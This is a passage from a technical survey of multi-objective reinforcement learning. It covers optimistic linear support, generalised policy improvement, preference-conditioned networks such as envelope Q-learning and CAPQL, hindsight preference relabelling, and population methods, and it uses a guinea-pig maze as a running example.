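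In *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek apply the method to agents that can't fully observe their state. They reuse policies and value functions from earlier runs instead of starting each run from scratch. This combines the choice of corners with Natarajan and Tadepalli's idea of building on old policies.

### When the learner is only nearly optimal

The ceilings are correct only if every run finds an optimal policy. Suppose the run at a hay weight of 0.5 returned stash 4, worth 0.55, instead of stash 3, worth 0.6. One of the new corners would be at 0.46, where the best known utility is 0.538. Because the algorithm would treat 0.55 as the best possible value at 0.5, it would compute a ceiling of 0.585 at this corner. But stash 3 is worth 0.6 there, so the possible gain would appear to be 0.046 when it is really 0.062. The apparent gain at the other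 new corner is 0.043, so a designer who had asked for a loss of at most 0.05 would stop with a false guarantee. If the run at 0.5 had returned stash 1 again, the algorithm would have stopped with two policies and wrongly reported the set as complete.

Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, in *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty*, correct for this when the learner has a known maximum error. They add that error to the ceiling, which would raise it from 0.585 to 0.635 in the example. A new policy can also beat an old one at every weight, so they recompute all the corners after finding each new policy. They prove that the search still ends after finitely many runs and produces an approximate convex coverage set, which offers every user a policy whose utility is within the learner's maximum error of the best.

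If the maximum error is unknown, as is usual with neural networks, the algorithm can't compute reliable ceilings. It then tests untried corners in random order and still converges, but with no guarantee of quality.

The approximate version can still be worth using. Roijers and colleagues planned road maintenance for two contractors with three jobs each, trading off cost against traffic delays when jobs might overrun. Computing the exact set took 40 minutes on average and up to 3.5 hours. The approximate method, using a faster planner with 10 seconds per run, took about a minute and found an optimal set for a third of the problems. With 20 seconds per run, it took under three minutes and found one for 42%.

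A second algorithm is for cases where the designer knows something about the users, such as that they care more about cost than delay. It draws weights from the likely range and improves the policies for those weights. In a similar amount of time, its largest error within that range was about a quarter lower than the general method's, but it did not solve more problems optimally.

### Building a better policy from old ones

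So far, a user with new weights gets the best of the stored policies. An agent can sometimes do better by combining them. The technique, called generalised policy improvement, comes from research on transferring skills between tasks. In that research, each step has a list of features $\boldsymbol{\phi}$. A delivery robot's features, for example, might record parcels delivered and battery charge used. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy:

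$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, \boldsymbol{\phi}_1 + \gamma\, \boldsymbol{\phi}_2 + \gamma^2\, \boldsymbol{\phi}_3 + \dots \,\big|\, s, a \big]$$

If the reward in every task is a weighted sum of the features, the agent can evaluate an old policy on a new task by multiplying that policy's successor features by the new weights. When the features are the rewards for separate objectives, successor features are vector-valued action values, $\mathbf{q}^{\pi}(s,a)$.

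Given a set $\Pi$ of stored policies and a user's weights, generalised policy improvement chooses the action

$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s; \mathbf{w}) \in \arg\max_{a} \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

In each state, the agent compares every pairing of an action with a stored policy to follow afterward, and takes the action from the best pairing. It repeats this comparison in the next state, so it can switch policies.

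Suppose a longer maze has two junctions with a meal at each. At the first junction, the guinea pig can eat 1 unit of hay or 0.4 of carrot, and at the second, 0.4 of hay or 1 of carrot. One stored policy always eats hay and earns (1.4, 0), while another always eats carrot and earns (0, 1.4). For Louis, who likes both foods equally, each policy is worth 0.7. But eating hay at the first junction and then following the carrot policy earns (1, 1), which is worth 1. Louis therefore starts with hay, then compares the options again at the second junction and chooses carrot. He gets more than either stored policy would give him, without any training for his weights.

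The combined policy is never worse than any stored one. To see why, compare following a stored policy $\pi$ from the next state $s'$ onwards with making one fresh comparison in $s'$ first:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}^{\pi'}(s',a')\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\Big]$$

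The left side is at least as large because its maximum includes the option of following $\pi$. The same reasoning applies to each further comparison, so an agent that makes a comparison in every state does at least as well as one that follows any single stored policy throughout.

This doesn't make the combined policy optimal. Each comparison considers one free action followed by a stored policy, so it can miss a plan that only pays off after two actions that no stored policy would take. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, adapt an earlier bound on the loss:

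$$q^*_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) - q^{\text{GPI}}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(r_{\max} \min_i \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_i \rVert + \delta\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the weights used in training, $r_{\max}$ is the length of the longest reward vector, and $\delta$ is the largest error of a stored policy at its own weights. Users whose weights are close to some trained weights therefore can't lose much. But the bound is loose: with a discount factor of 0.99, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a distance of 0.1, it allows a loss of 20 when the highest possible return is 100.

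### Ranking corners by guaranteed gains

In 2022, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva combined these ideas in an algorithm called SFOLS. It uses optimistic linear support to choose the training weights, stores the successor features of each policy, and uses generalised policy improvement to combine the policies for new users. They proved that once the policies form a convex coverage set, the agent can construct an optimal policy for any linear preference with no further training. Such a set already contains an optimal policy for each linear preference, so combining policies helps most while the set is incomplete.

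SFOLS uses optimistic ceilings, which may be far above anything a policy can achieve even when they are correct. The algorithm may therefore train on corners where there is little to gain. The ceilings can also be wrong if training ends before it reaches an optimal policy.

GPI-LS, which Alegre and colleagues introduced in 2023, also tests corner weights but ranks them by the improvement that the stored policies already guarantee:

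$$v^{\text{GPI}}_{\mathbf{w}} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} v^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}$$

In the maze with two junctions, the hay and carrot policies tie at equal weights, where each is worth 0.7. The ceiling there is 1.4, so the possible gain is 0.7. Generalised policy improvement guarantees a gain of 0.3, which is the most any policy can add, since the best plan is worth 1. In other cases, the guaranteed gain may be zero at a corner even though a better policy exists, so GPI-LS eventually tests every remaining corner before it stops.

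Each run of GPI-LS starts from the best stored policy for the chosen weights. If the run uses up its budget before training finishes, the algorithm can add the partly trained policy to the set and return to the same weights later. Alegre and colleagues prove that the set improves steadily and, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, becomes complete after a finite number of runs if the learner eventually finds optimal policies. If the learner stops within some error of the optimum, every user gets a utility within that error of their best.

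A second algorithm, GPI-PD, is also designed to learn more from each interaction with the environment. It learns a model that predicts the next state and the reward for each objective, and trains on simulated steps as well as real ones. Because the model predicts each objective separately, its simulated steps are useful for any weights. GPI-PD trains more often on steps from states where generalised policy improvement would change the current policy's estimated value the most. This makes sense because a policy that generalised policy improvement can't improve in any state is already optimal for its weights. One neural network, which takes the weights as an input, represents all the policies.

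Alegre and colleagues first compared the algorithms on Deep Sea Treasure, with only 4,000 training steps per iteration. GPI-LS quickly reached a maximum utility loss near zero, and GPI-PD improved even faster. SFOLS settled on a set that included suboptimal policies, which led it to choose the wrong weights. The theory behind SFOLS assumes that each run finds an optimal policy, so this result doesn't contradict it. Another algorithm, which trained on random weights, gave highly variable results and always ended up worse than GPI-LS and GPI-PD.

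The results were similar on Minecart, where the task is to collect two kinds of ore with a cart while using little fuel. Both new algorithms again reached a loss near zero. The algorithm with random weights learned slowest over the first ten iterations but slightly overtook SFOLS in the end. Three of the five researchers had also created SFOLS, so they are unlikely to have set it up badly out of unfamiliarity.

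In the last test, a simulated one-legged robot had to balance forward speed against jumping height. GPI-LS and GPI-PD achieved higher expected utility than an evolutionary method that trained six agents in parallel, each for 1.5 million steps, and had ten times as much interaction with the environment. The policies from GPI-PD dominated all but one of those that the evolutionary method found. The true coverage set for this task is unknown, so the experiment can't be used to measure how much utility users still lose.

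Optimistic linear support is still used alongside its successor, GPI-LS. The *Linear Support* module in MORL-Baselines, a software library for multi-objective reinforcement learning, implements both algorithms.

### How much data all preferences need

All these algorithms save training by choosing weights carefully. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, asks how much data any method would need to serve every linear preference. A learner collects one dataset before it knows the user's weights. It must then return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any weights and any starting state, without collecting more data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $m$ objectives and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is

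$$\widetilde{\Theta}\left(\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\, \min\{S,\ \log(em)\}\right)$$

The tilde hides logarithms of $S$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The fraction is the known sample complexity of learning a policy for one fixed reward. Covering all preferences multiplies it by $\log(em)$, which equals $1 + \ln m$. This factor is 1.7 for two objectives, 3.3 for ten and 5.6 for a hundred. Earlier bounds for this setting grew in proportion to the number of objectives, so a hundred objectives would have required fifty times as many samples as two. Wang also proves a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so no way of choosing samples can do substantially better in the worst case.

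The growth is slow because the same data can be used for different preferences. Any weighted mix of $m$ reward functions can be approximated closely, in every state and action, by an average of $k$ of them drawn at random in proportion to their weights, if $k is large enough. The necessary $k$ depends on the accuracy and the size of the table but not on $m$. There are at most $m^k$ such averages, so a finite list of rewards can approximate all the preferences. The number of samples needed to cover a list grows only with the logarithm of its length, which here is at most $k \log m$. Covering the finest list directly would still take too many samples, so the proof moves from coarse approximations to finer ones and bounds the error added at each step.

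The amount of data the learner needs stops growing once the logarithm of the number of objectives reaches the number of states. At that point, the learner can estimate the transitions well enough for any reward function with values between 0 and 1.

The method behind the upper bound samples every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to plan when a preference arrives. This removes the need to choose training weights but requires strong assumptions. The states and actions must be few enough to list in a table, the learner must know all the reward functions, and there must be a simulator that can start from any state and action. An agent exploring a real environment can't jump to arbitrary states. Wang also counts only samples, not the computation needed to plan for each new user.

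The theorem describes how the number of samples grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of that number. Suppose a table has 240 entries, as in Deep Sea Treasure, and there are two objectives, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9. The logarithmic part of the proof then uses about five trillion samples per entry to keep every user's loss below a tenth of the maximum return with 95% confidence.

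## One neural network for all preferences

Neighbouring preferences often call for similar behaviour. A robot that should use slightly less energy still has to keep its balance, and a separate network for the new weights would have to learn balancing all over again. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input alongside the state:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$$

With the preference weights fixed, the network is an ordinary policy, and changing the weights can change the policy. The policy set is all the behaviours the network produces as the weights vary, so nobody has to store policies separately or decide in advance how many to keep. GPI-PD also represents its policies this way.

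The term "single-policy" is confusing because papers use it in two senses. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to preference-conditioned methods because these train only one network. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, apply it to methods that find the best policy for one known preference. If we count behaviours instead of networks, preference-conditioned methods are multi-policy, although a network that accepts every preference may still behave the same way for many of them.

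### Remembering earlier preferences

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues built an early network of this kind for users whose weights change during training. In their Minecart game, the network receives an image and the current weights, and outputs a vector of three values, one per objective, for each of the six actions. The agent takes the action whose vector has the highest weighted sum.

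A network that trains only on the current weights gradually loses its policies for earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore train on every stored step twice, once for the current weights and once for randomly chosen past weights. The agent's memory can also become one-sided, since an agent that has been collecting one ore for a long time has few recent examples of collecting the other. So they add a second memory of complete runs, chosen to have widely spread return vectors.

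The table shows the average regret per run on Minecart. Regret is the gap between the best possible utility and the utility the agent achieved. All the agents had the second memory.

| Agent | Sudden changes of weights | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, weights not an input | 0.285 | 0.430 |
| A stored network for each useful policy | 0.191 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current and past weights | 0.180 | 0.219 |
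| The same, current weights only | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| The same, random past weights only | 0.220 | 0.287 |
| Random past weights only, one value per action instead of a vector | 0.308 | 0.430 |

Storing separate networks worked almost as well when the weights stayed fixed for 50,000 steps at a time. When the weights shifted continuously, no network had time to learn accurate values, and the agent kept going back to old networks that overestimated their returns. The last two rows differ in whether the network outputs vectors. Outputting vectors helped considerably, even though the agent only needs a weighted sum to choose an action.

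### Borrowing a solution from other weights

Envelope Q-learning, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues introduced, makes further use of these vectors. Let $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ be the network's estimate of the return vector for a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$. In the conditioned network of 2019, the training target for a step with reward $\mathbf{r}$ and next state $s'$ is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w})$$

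This compares actions, but only uses the estimates for the user's own weights. Envelope Q-learning also searches the estimates for other weights $\mathbf{w}'$:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\, \mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}')$$

The user's own weights $\mathbf{w}$ still do the scoring. The other weights only supply candidates.

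Suppose a corridor with no food leads to the junction in the guinea pig's maze, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the junction, the network's best estimate for Louis, whose weights are (0.5, 0.5), is the hay stash with rewards (1, 0), worth 0.5 to him. For weights of (0.55, 0.45), training has already found the mixed stash with rewards (0.6, 0.6). The ordinary update passes (0.9, 0) back to the corridor for Louis, worth 0.45. The envelope update scores both estimates with Louis's weights, selects the mixed stash because it is worth 0.6 to him, and passes back (0.54, 0.54), worth 0.54. Louis's estimate improves without the agent rediscovering the mixed stash under his weights.

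Generalised policy improvement makes a similar search when an agent chooses an action. Envelope Q-learning searches during training, so the borrowed solution becomes part of the network's own estimates. Taking the maximum over more candidates also makes it more likely that the chosen value is an overestimate. Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning, a standard technique for reducing overestimation.

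They prove that the update converges, using a distance that compares two sets of estimates by the utilities they imply:

$$d(\mathbf{Q}, \mathbf{Q}') = \sup_{s,\, a,\, \mathbf{w}} \big|\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \big(\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{Q}'(s,a,\mathbf{w})\big) \big|$$

Each complete round of updates multiplies the distance from the optimum by at most $\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the distance to less than a tenth of its initial value. The distance can be zero even if the vectors differ. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) are both worth 0.6 to an animal with a hay weight of 0.6, so the algorithm may converge to either.

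Ordinary updates also converge for each fixed choice of weights if they are exact and cover every state and action, so the theoretical advantage is speed. The proof also assumes exact updates for every preference, but in practice the algorithm trains a neural network and searches only a random sample of weights at each update.

### Fitting the vector, then the utility

The network also needs a measure of error to minimise. Yang and colleagues combine two:

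$$L = (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{Q} \rVert^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}|\,\big]$$

The first part compares the vectors, and the second compares only their utilities. Suppose the target for Louis is (0.6, 0.6) and the network predicts (0.8, 0.4). Both are worth 0.6 to him, so the second part is zero, even though no stash contains (0.8, 0.4). If training used only that part, the network could learn vectors that match no real outcome and then offer them to other users.

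The first part prevents this but is hard to minimise alone. The best outcome can jump from one stash to another as the weights change, which makes the error an uneven function of the network's parameters. Training therefore starts with $\lambda = 0$, which keeps the predictions close to real returns, and slowly raises $\lambda$ to 1.

The reward vector of a step doesn't depend on the preference weights, so the algorithm can train on each stored step with many randomly drawn preferences without further interaction with the environment. In the experiments, drawing more preferences per step improved the results of both the ordinary and the envelope update.

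### From treasure hunting to restaurant bookings

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm in four domains. The first was the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure. The second was a binary tree with a fruit at the end of each branch, where each fruit contains different amounts of six nutrients. A tree of depth six has 64 fruits, and each is best for some weights. In the third, a dialogue system helps users book restaurants and has to balance completing the task against keeping the conversation short. The fourth was Super Mario Bros. with five objectives: moving forward, saving time, staying alive, collecting coins and eliminating enemies.

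For the first two domains, they measured a coverage ratio, which is the harmonic mean of the share of found outcomes that are optimal and the share of optimal outcomes that the agent found. For the other domains, they averaged utility over random preferences. They compared the results with those of the conditioned network and diverse memory of Abels and colleagues.

| Domain | Measure | Ordinary update | Envelope update |
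|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Coverage ratio | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Fruit tree, 64 fruits | Coverage ratio | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

Deep Sea Treasure leaves almost no room for improvement. The fruit tree gives clearer evidence, because its many solutions make borrowing useful and the results varied little between runs. Both updates did worse with 128 fruits than with 32, but the envelope update still did better than the other. The Mario score nearly doubled but varied widely. Based on the reported means and spreads over five runs per method, the differences for Mario and the dialogue system are significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test.

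The dialogue experiment shows most directly what a user gains. As the weight on success rose, the conditioned agents completed more bookings, while agents trained on one fixed mix completed the same share whatever the weight. The envelope agent had the highest success rate when success mattered more than brevity. A conditioned network that used optimistic linear support to choose its training weights reached an average utility of 2.53. Yang and colleagues didn't run it on the fruit tree or Mario because computing the corner weights becomes intractable with more than three objectives.

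### Inferring preferences from a score

A user may be unable to state any preference weights. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that receives only scalar scores after training and has to infer the preference behind them. The network stays fixed while the agent draws weights from a bell-shaped distribution, acts on them, and shifts the centre of the distribution towards weights that earn higher scores. The agent needs little data because it searches over a few preference weights instead of all the network's parameters.

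In the fruit tree environment, each of six test tasks rewarded a single nutrient. After 15 runs, the agent had put between 75% and 96% of the weight on that nutrient.

Inferring the weights was harder in Mario, where each of five tasks again rewarded one objective and the agent had 100 runs to find it. The agent gave the right objective the largest weight in three tasks, including 70% for coins. It put slightly more weight on staying alive than on saving time when the score rewarded saving time, and more on coins than on eliminating enemies when the score rewarded eliminating enemies. Yang and colleagues describe the inferred weights as well aligned overall, which is generous for those two tasks. The weights are harder to tell apart because objectives in a game are correlated. For example, a player who stays alive longer has more time to collect coins. These tests used only users who care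 about one objective, so they don't show how well the method recovers preferences that balance several.

### A common test suite and a smoother policy

Researchers now mostly compare such networks on MO-Gymnasium, an open-source library of test tasks. It gives algorithms a common interface to the tasks, in which each step returns a reward vector (Farama Foundation, *MO-Gymnasium is a standardized API and a suite of environments*). Its first mature version was released in June 2023 (Farama Foundation, *Release Notes*). The library has more than 20 tasks, according to *C-MORL* (2024). Many involve simulated robots, such as the one-legged hopper from the GPI-PD experiments.

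*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the library the field's standard testbed and uses envelope Q-learning as a baseline, five years after that method was published. *MO-Playground* (2026) is a newer toolkit that runs many robot simulations in parallel on graphics processors.

Robots need continuous actions, such as the force at each joint, which a network can't list one by one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) introduced CAPQL for this setting. CAPQL uses one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. Both take the preference weights as input.

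CAPQL also adds a bonus to the agent's objective for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. With linear utilities alone, the best outcome can change abruptly, as it does in the maze when the hay weight passes 0.6. The bonus rounds off the corners of the set of achievable values, so the outcome changes continuously with the weights.

A small version of the maze shows the effect. For a single choice with an entropy bonus, the best policy picks each stash with a probability proportional to $e^{u/\alpha}$, where $u$ is its utility and $\alpha$ the size of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the average meal changes as follows:

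| Hay weight | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.71, 0.44) |
| 0.60 | Tie between (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) | (0.79, 0.31) |
| 0.61 | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0.17) |

A user can now adjust the average trade-off gradually, but in any single run the animal still eats at one stash. It occasionally goes to stash 4, which no linear utility favours. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves a similar continuity for a non-linear formula in tabular problems.

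### Networks that ignore the weights

Theoretical continuity doesn't guarantee that a trained network covers the whole range. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained CAPQL and several other methods for five million steps on MO-Gymnasium's robots. Some methods, including CAPQL, found only one or two Pareto-optimal outcomes on the two-objective tasks with a four-legged ant and a humanoid, whatever weights the user supplied.

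Ambadkar and colleagues see two causes. One is that most methods combine the objectives before updating the policy, so opposing signals cancel. If an action raises speed by 1 and worsens energy use by 1, the signal for a user who weights them equally is zero. In their measurements, cancellation removed 60–65% of the signal's total size. Some of this cancellation is correct, since that user is indifferent to the action. Their own method, D³PO, limits the size of each objective's update separately and applies the weights afterwards. Its performance dropped considerably when they changed it to combine the objectives first, which is stronger evidence for their explanation.

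The other cause is that the network can settle on one safe behaviour for everyone. D³PO counters this with a penalty that compares the policy for $\mathbf{w}$ with the policy for slightly different weights $\mathbf{w}'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}')\big) - \alpha \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}' \rVert_1 \big)^2\Big]$$

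$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\alpha$ here sets how fast they should diverge as the weights move apart. On the humanoid, D³PO reached an expected utility of 556, compared with 311 for CAPQL and 367 for the best other method. Without the penalty, D³PO's front on the humanoid shrank to a single point.

The penalty assumes that behaviour should change steadily with the weights. In the maze, a steady change would be wrong for animals with hay weights between 0.4 and 0.6, which should all go to the same stash.

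### Learning from the trade-off achieved

Reusing data can also improve coverage. In tasks where an agent must reach a goal, hindsight experience replay reuses failed attempts. If a robot arm tries to push a block to one spot but the block ends up at another, the algorithm also stores the run as a success at reaching the second spot. The new label is correct because the block did get there.

The analogous step for preferences is to replace the weights the agent was given with the trade-off it achieved. If a hopper is supposed to save energy but produces a fast, wasteful run, the algorithm labels that run as an example for users who want speed. Envelope Q-learning also trains on old steps with new weights, but it draws the weights at random, regardless of how the run turned out.

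Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) added relabelling to CAPQL in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method keeps every original step and adds copies with new weights. Some copies have weights close to the requested ones, while others, added after a run ends, have weights derived from the run's returns. Relabelled steps make up 30% to 70% of each training batch, and in some settings a filter rejects new weights that fit the returns badly. They trained with and without relabelling on six robots, for 300,000 steps and five random seeds.

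Bonin and colleagues tested the achieved trade-off itself as a label. They ran four algorithms (CAPQL, GPI-PD and two hybrids that swap one component between them) on each of nine MO-Gymnasium tasks, for 36 settings. Most comparisons used 16 seeds, and every run lasted 150,000 steps.

Bonin and colleagues first had to fix the usual labelling formula, which replaces negative returns with zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Energy costs are always negative, so a run with returns of (3, −2) gets weights of (1, 0), and the network never trains on users who care about energy. On the four tasks with such a cost, 86–100% of the labels were useless. Their version instead rescales each objective by its observed range. On the two-objective ant task, this change eliminated all the harm that relabelling had appeared to cause.

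Even with the repaired formula, relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 settings, made no clear difference in 16 and increased it in one. The effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the spread between runs, ranged from −4.03 for GPI-PD on the half-cheetah, a running robot, to +1.03 for GPI-PD on the three-objective ant.

### What the collapse looks like

A hopper asked to balance speed against jumping height may fall after a few dozen steps, having only shuffled a short way forward. Relabelling then trains the critic as if the user had wanted this shuffle. After many such runs, nearly all the training labels come from one small region of the preference space, and the critic is barely trained on the rest. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse.

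They measure it in two ways. Effective coverage counts the trade-offs that the agent offers, taking into account the share $\rho_k$ of preferences for which each outcome is best:

$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k\Big)$$

In the maze, stashes 1, 2 and 3 are best for 40%, 40% and 20% of the hay weights, which gives a coverage of 2.9. An agent that always ran to stash 1 would have a coverage of 1.

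Abandoned preference mass, which also takes utility into account, is the share of preferences for which the agent achieves less than 90% of the utility that the same algorithm achieves without relabelling. For every animal with a hay weight below 0.54, the agent that always runs to stash 1 achieves less than 90% of the utility of an agent that can reach all three useful stashes. These animals make up 54% of the total, so the abandoned preference mass is 54%.

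In the harmed settings, relabelling abandoned 69% of the preferences on average. Expected utility tended to fall more where this share was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that both numbers come from the same outcomes, so the correlation doesn't show what caused the harm. "Collapse" also doesn't describe every case well. CAPQL on the two-objective hopper abandoned 100% of the preferences but still produced a varied front, with worse outcomes everywhere.

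Bonin and colleagues varied the labels on that hopper, which gives some evidence about the cause. Relabelling only a quarter or half of the steps did no harm that they found. Relabelling three quarters had an effect of −0.49, and relabelling every step had an effect of −3.48. Less noisy labels recovered only 7% of the loss, so a few bad labels are not the main problem. The critic also usually fitted the achieved trade-offs better than the requested ones, as one would expect if it specialised in the achieved ones.

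Their remedy is to mix the two sets of weights:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}} = 0.75\, \mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\, \mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}}$$

If the user asked for (0.2, 0.8) and the run achieved (0.9, 0.1), the algorithm trains with a mix of the two, (0.375, 0.625). Since the requested weights vary widely, the mixed weights do too. With the same mixing ratio everywhere, 16 of the 19 settings that relabelling had harmed returned to roughly their original performance, and the abandoned share fell from 69% to 6%. Relabelling had done little damage to the other three. The one setting that relabelling had improved did even better with mixing, but one that relabelling hadn't affected got worse.

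### Do the two studies disagree?

Both studies ran CAPQL on the same six tasks, so it is possible to compare them directly:

| Task | Expected utility without and with relabelling, Shianifar and colleagues | Effect of full relabelling, Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,371 → 2,943 | −3.48 |
| Walker | 1,056 → 1,321 | −2.16 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,617 → 1,603 | −0.63 |
| Humanoid | 323 → 1,613 | +0.12 |
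| Ant | 1,823 → 2,061 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 → 22.1 | −0.48 |

The hopper and walker results conflict, but the two studies use relabelled steps differently. Shianifar and colleagues keep the requested weights and mix relabelled steps into the batches. Bonin and colleagues also describe storing relabelled steps alongside the originals, but their −3.48 for the hopper matches the result with every step relabelled. They also found that half the steps can be relabelled safely, so it is unsurprising that Shianifar and colleagues saw no harm.

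The gains are harder to reconcile. Mixed weights restored CAPQL's original performance on the hopper and walker but did not clearly improve on it, and they made no difference on the humanoid, where Shianifar and colleagues report a fivefold improvement. They trained for twice as long and used fewer seeds. They also compared only the complete method with plain CAPQL, so it is unclear which kind of copy helped.

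The copies with nearby weights seem the more likely explanation. The formula for return-based labels turns negative returns into tiny positive numbers, which nearly reproduces the problem with energy costs. For example, a run with returns of (50, −5) would get almost all its weight on speed. Four of the six tasks have an energy cost. Testing the nearby copies alone and running the complete method with more seeds would both help settle the question.

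### One model for several robots

All these networks learn one task at a time. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the envelope Q-learning team) presents FP2, a model trained across both preferences and tasks. FP2 learns offline, from recorded runs instead of its own trial and error. The runs come from D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million demonstrations on six simulated-robot tasks.

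FP2 generates short sequences of states and actions. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it, guided by the current state, the weights and a text such as "run economically". Training has three stages:

1. Pre-training uses 70% of the data, including many mediocre runs, to teach the model a broad range of behaviour.
2. Mid-training continues with the best runs only, meaning those on the first two Pareto fronts of the dataset.
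3. Post-training adapts the model to new preferences or a new task with a little extra data, while a penalty keeps its parameters close to their earlier values.

The excluded 30% of the data covers particular regions of the preference space, so the researchers could test whether the model fills the gaps. FP2 had a larger hypervolume than MODULI, the strongest earlier offline method, on 11 of 12 test sets derived from expert demonstrations. Over all 36 comparisons, the median gain in hypervolume was only about 1%, while the spacing between outcomes improved by 29%. FP2 mainly fills in the front more evenly without pushing it much further out, which is consistent with it being able to learn only from existing runs.

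In the missing regions, FP2 did well even without further training. On the two-objective hopper, it scored a hypervolume of 1.95, while a model trained from scratch for 1,000 steps reached 0.91. Post-training FP2 for 1,000 steps lowered its score on this task slightly, to 1.89, but improved its scores on the other five.

Yang and colleagues tested transfer between tasks by training a model on five of the six tasks and adapting it to the sixth with 1,000 training steps. The adapted model did better than one trained from scratch, and better than MODULI with the same data and number of steps. They take this as evidence that FP2 learns something general about trade-offs, but concede that the gain might come simply from having seen many robot movements. A control model trained on the same movements without preferences could help separate the two explanations. The held-out task also isn't always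 very new, because two of the six tasks use the same hopping robot with different objectives, and the model trains on one when the other is held out.

FP2's text descriptions come from fixed templates that translate the weights into words, so the experiments don't test how the model handles a user's own phrasing. Removing the text barely changed performance on five of the six tasks, but removing the numerical weights reduced it on all six. The main experiments also give the model exact measurements of the robot's state, which a robot relying on a camera would not have.

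## Populations of policies for simulated robots

A preference-conditioned network uses the same parameters for every user, and some of these networks end up behaving almost the same for everyone. The alternative is to keep a population of policies, each with its own parameters. Optimistic linear support builds such a set one full training run at a time. But training a simulated robot may take tens of millions of steps, so population methods usually train several policies in parallel for a short time, check how the front has changed, then choose which policies to train further and in which direction.

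### Predicting where training will pay off

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, base this decision on a small statistical model. Their algorithm has four steps, and it repeats the last three:

1. Warm-up: train several policies from random starting parameters, each with different weights. Early progress is too noisy to predict.
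2. Prediction: for each policy, estimate how a short round of training would change each objective under different weights.
3. Selection: choose the pairs of policy and weights that should improve the set the most.
4. Training: train the chosen pairs in parallel and store every policy that no other dominates.

The prediction for one policy and one objective is an S-shaped curve, where $w$ is the weight on that objective:

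$$\Delta(w) = A\,\frac{e^{a(w-b)}-1}{e^{a(w-b)}+1} + c$$

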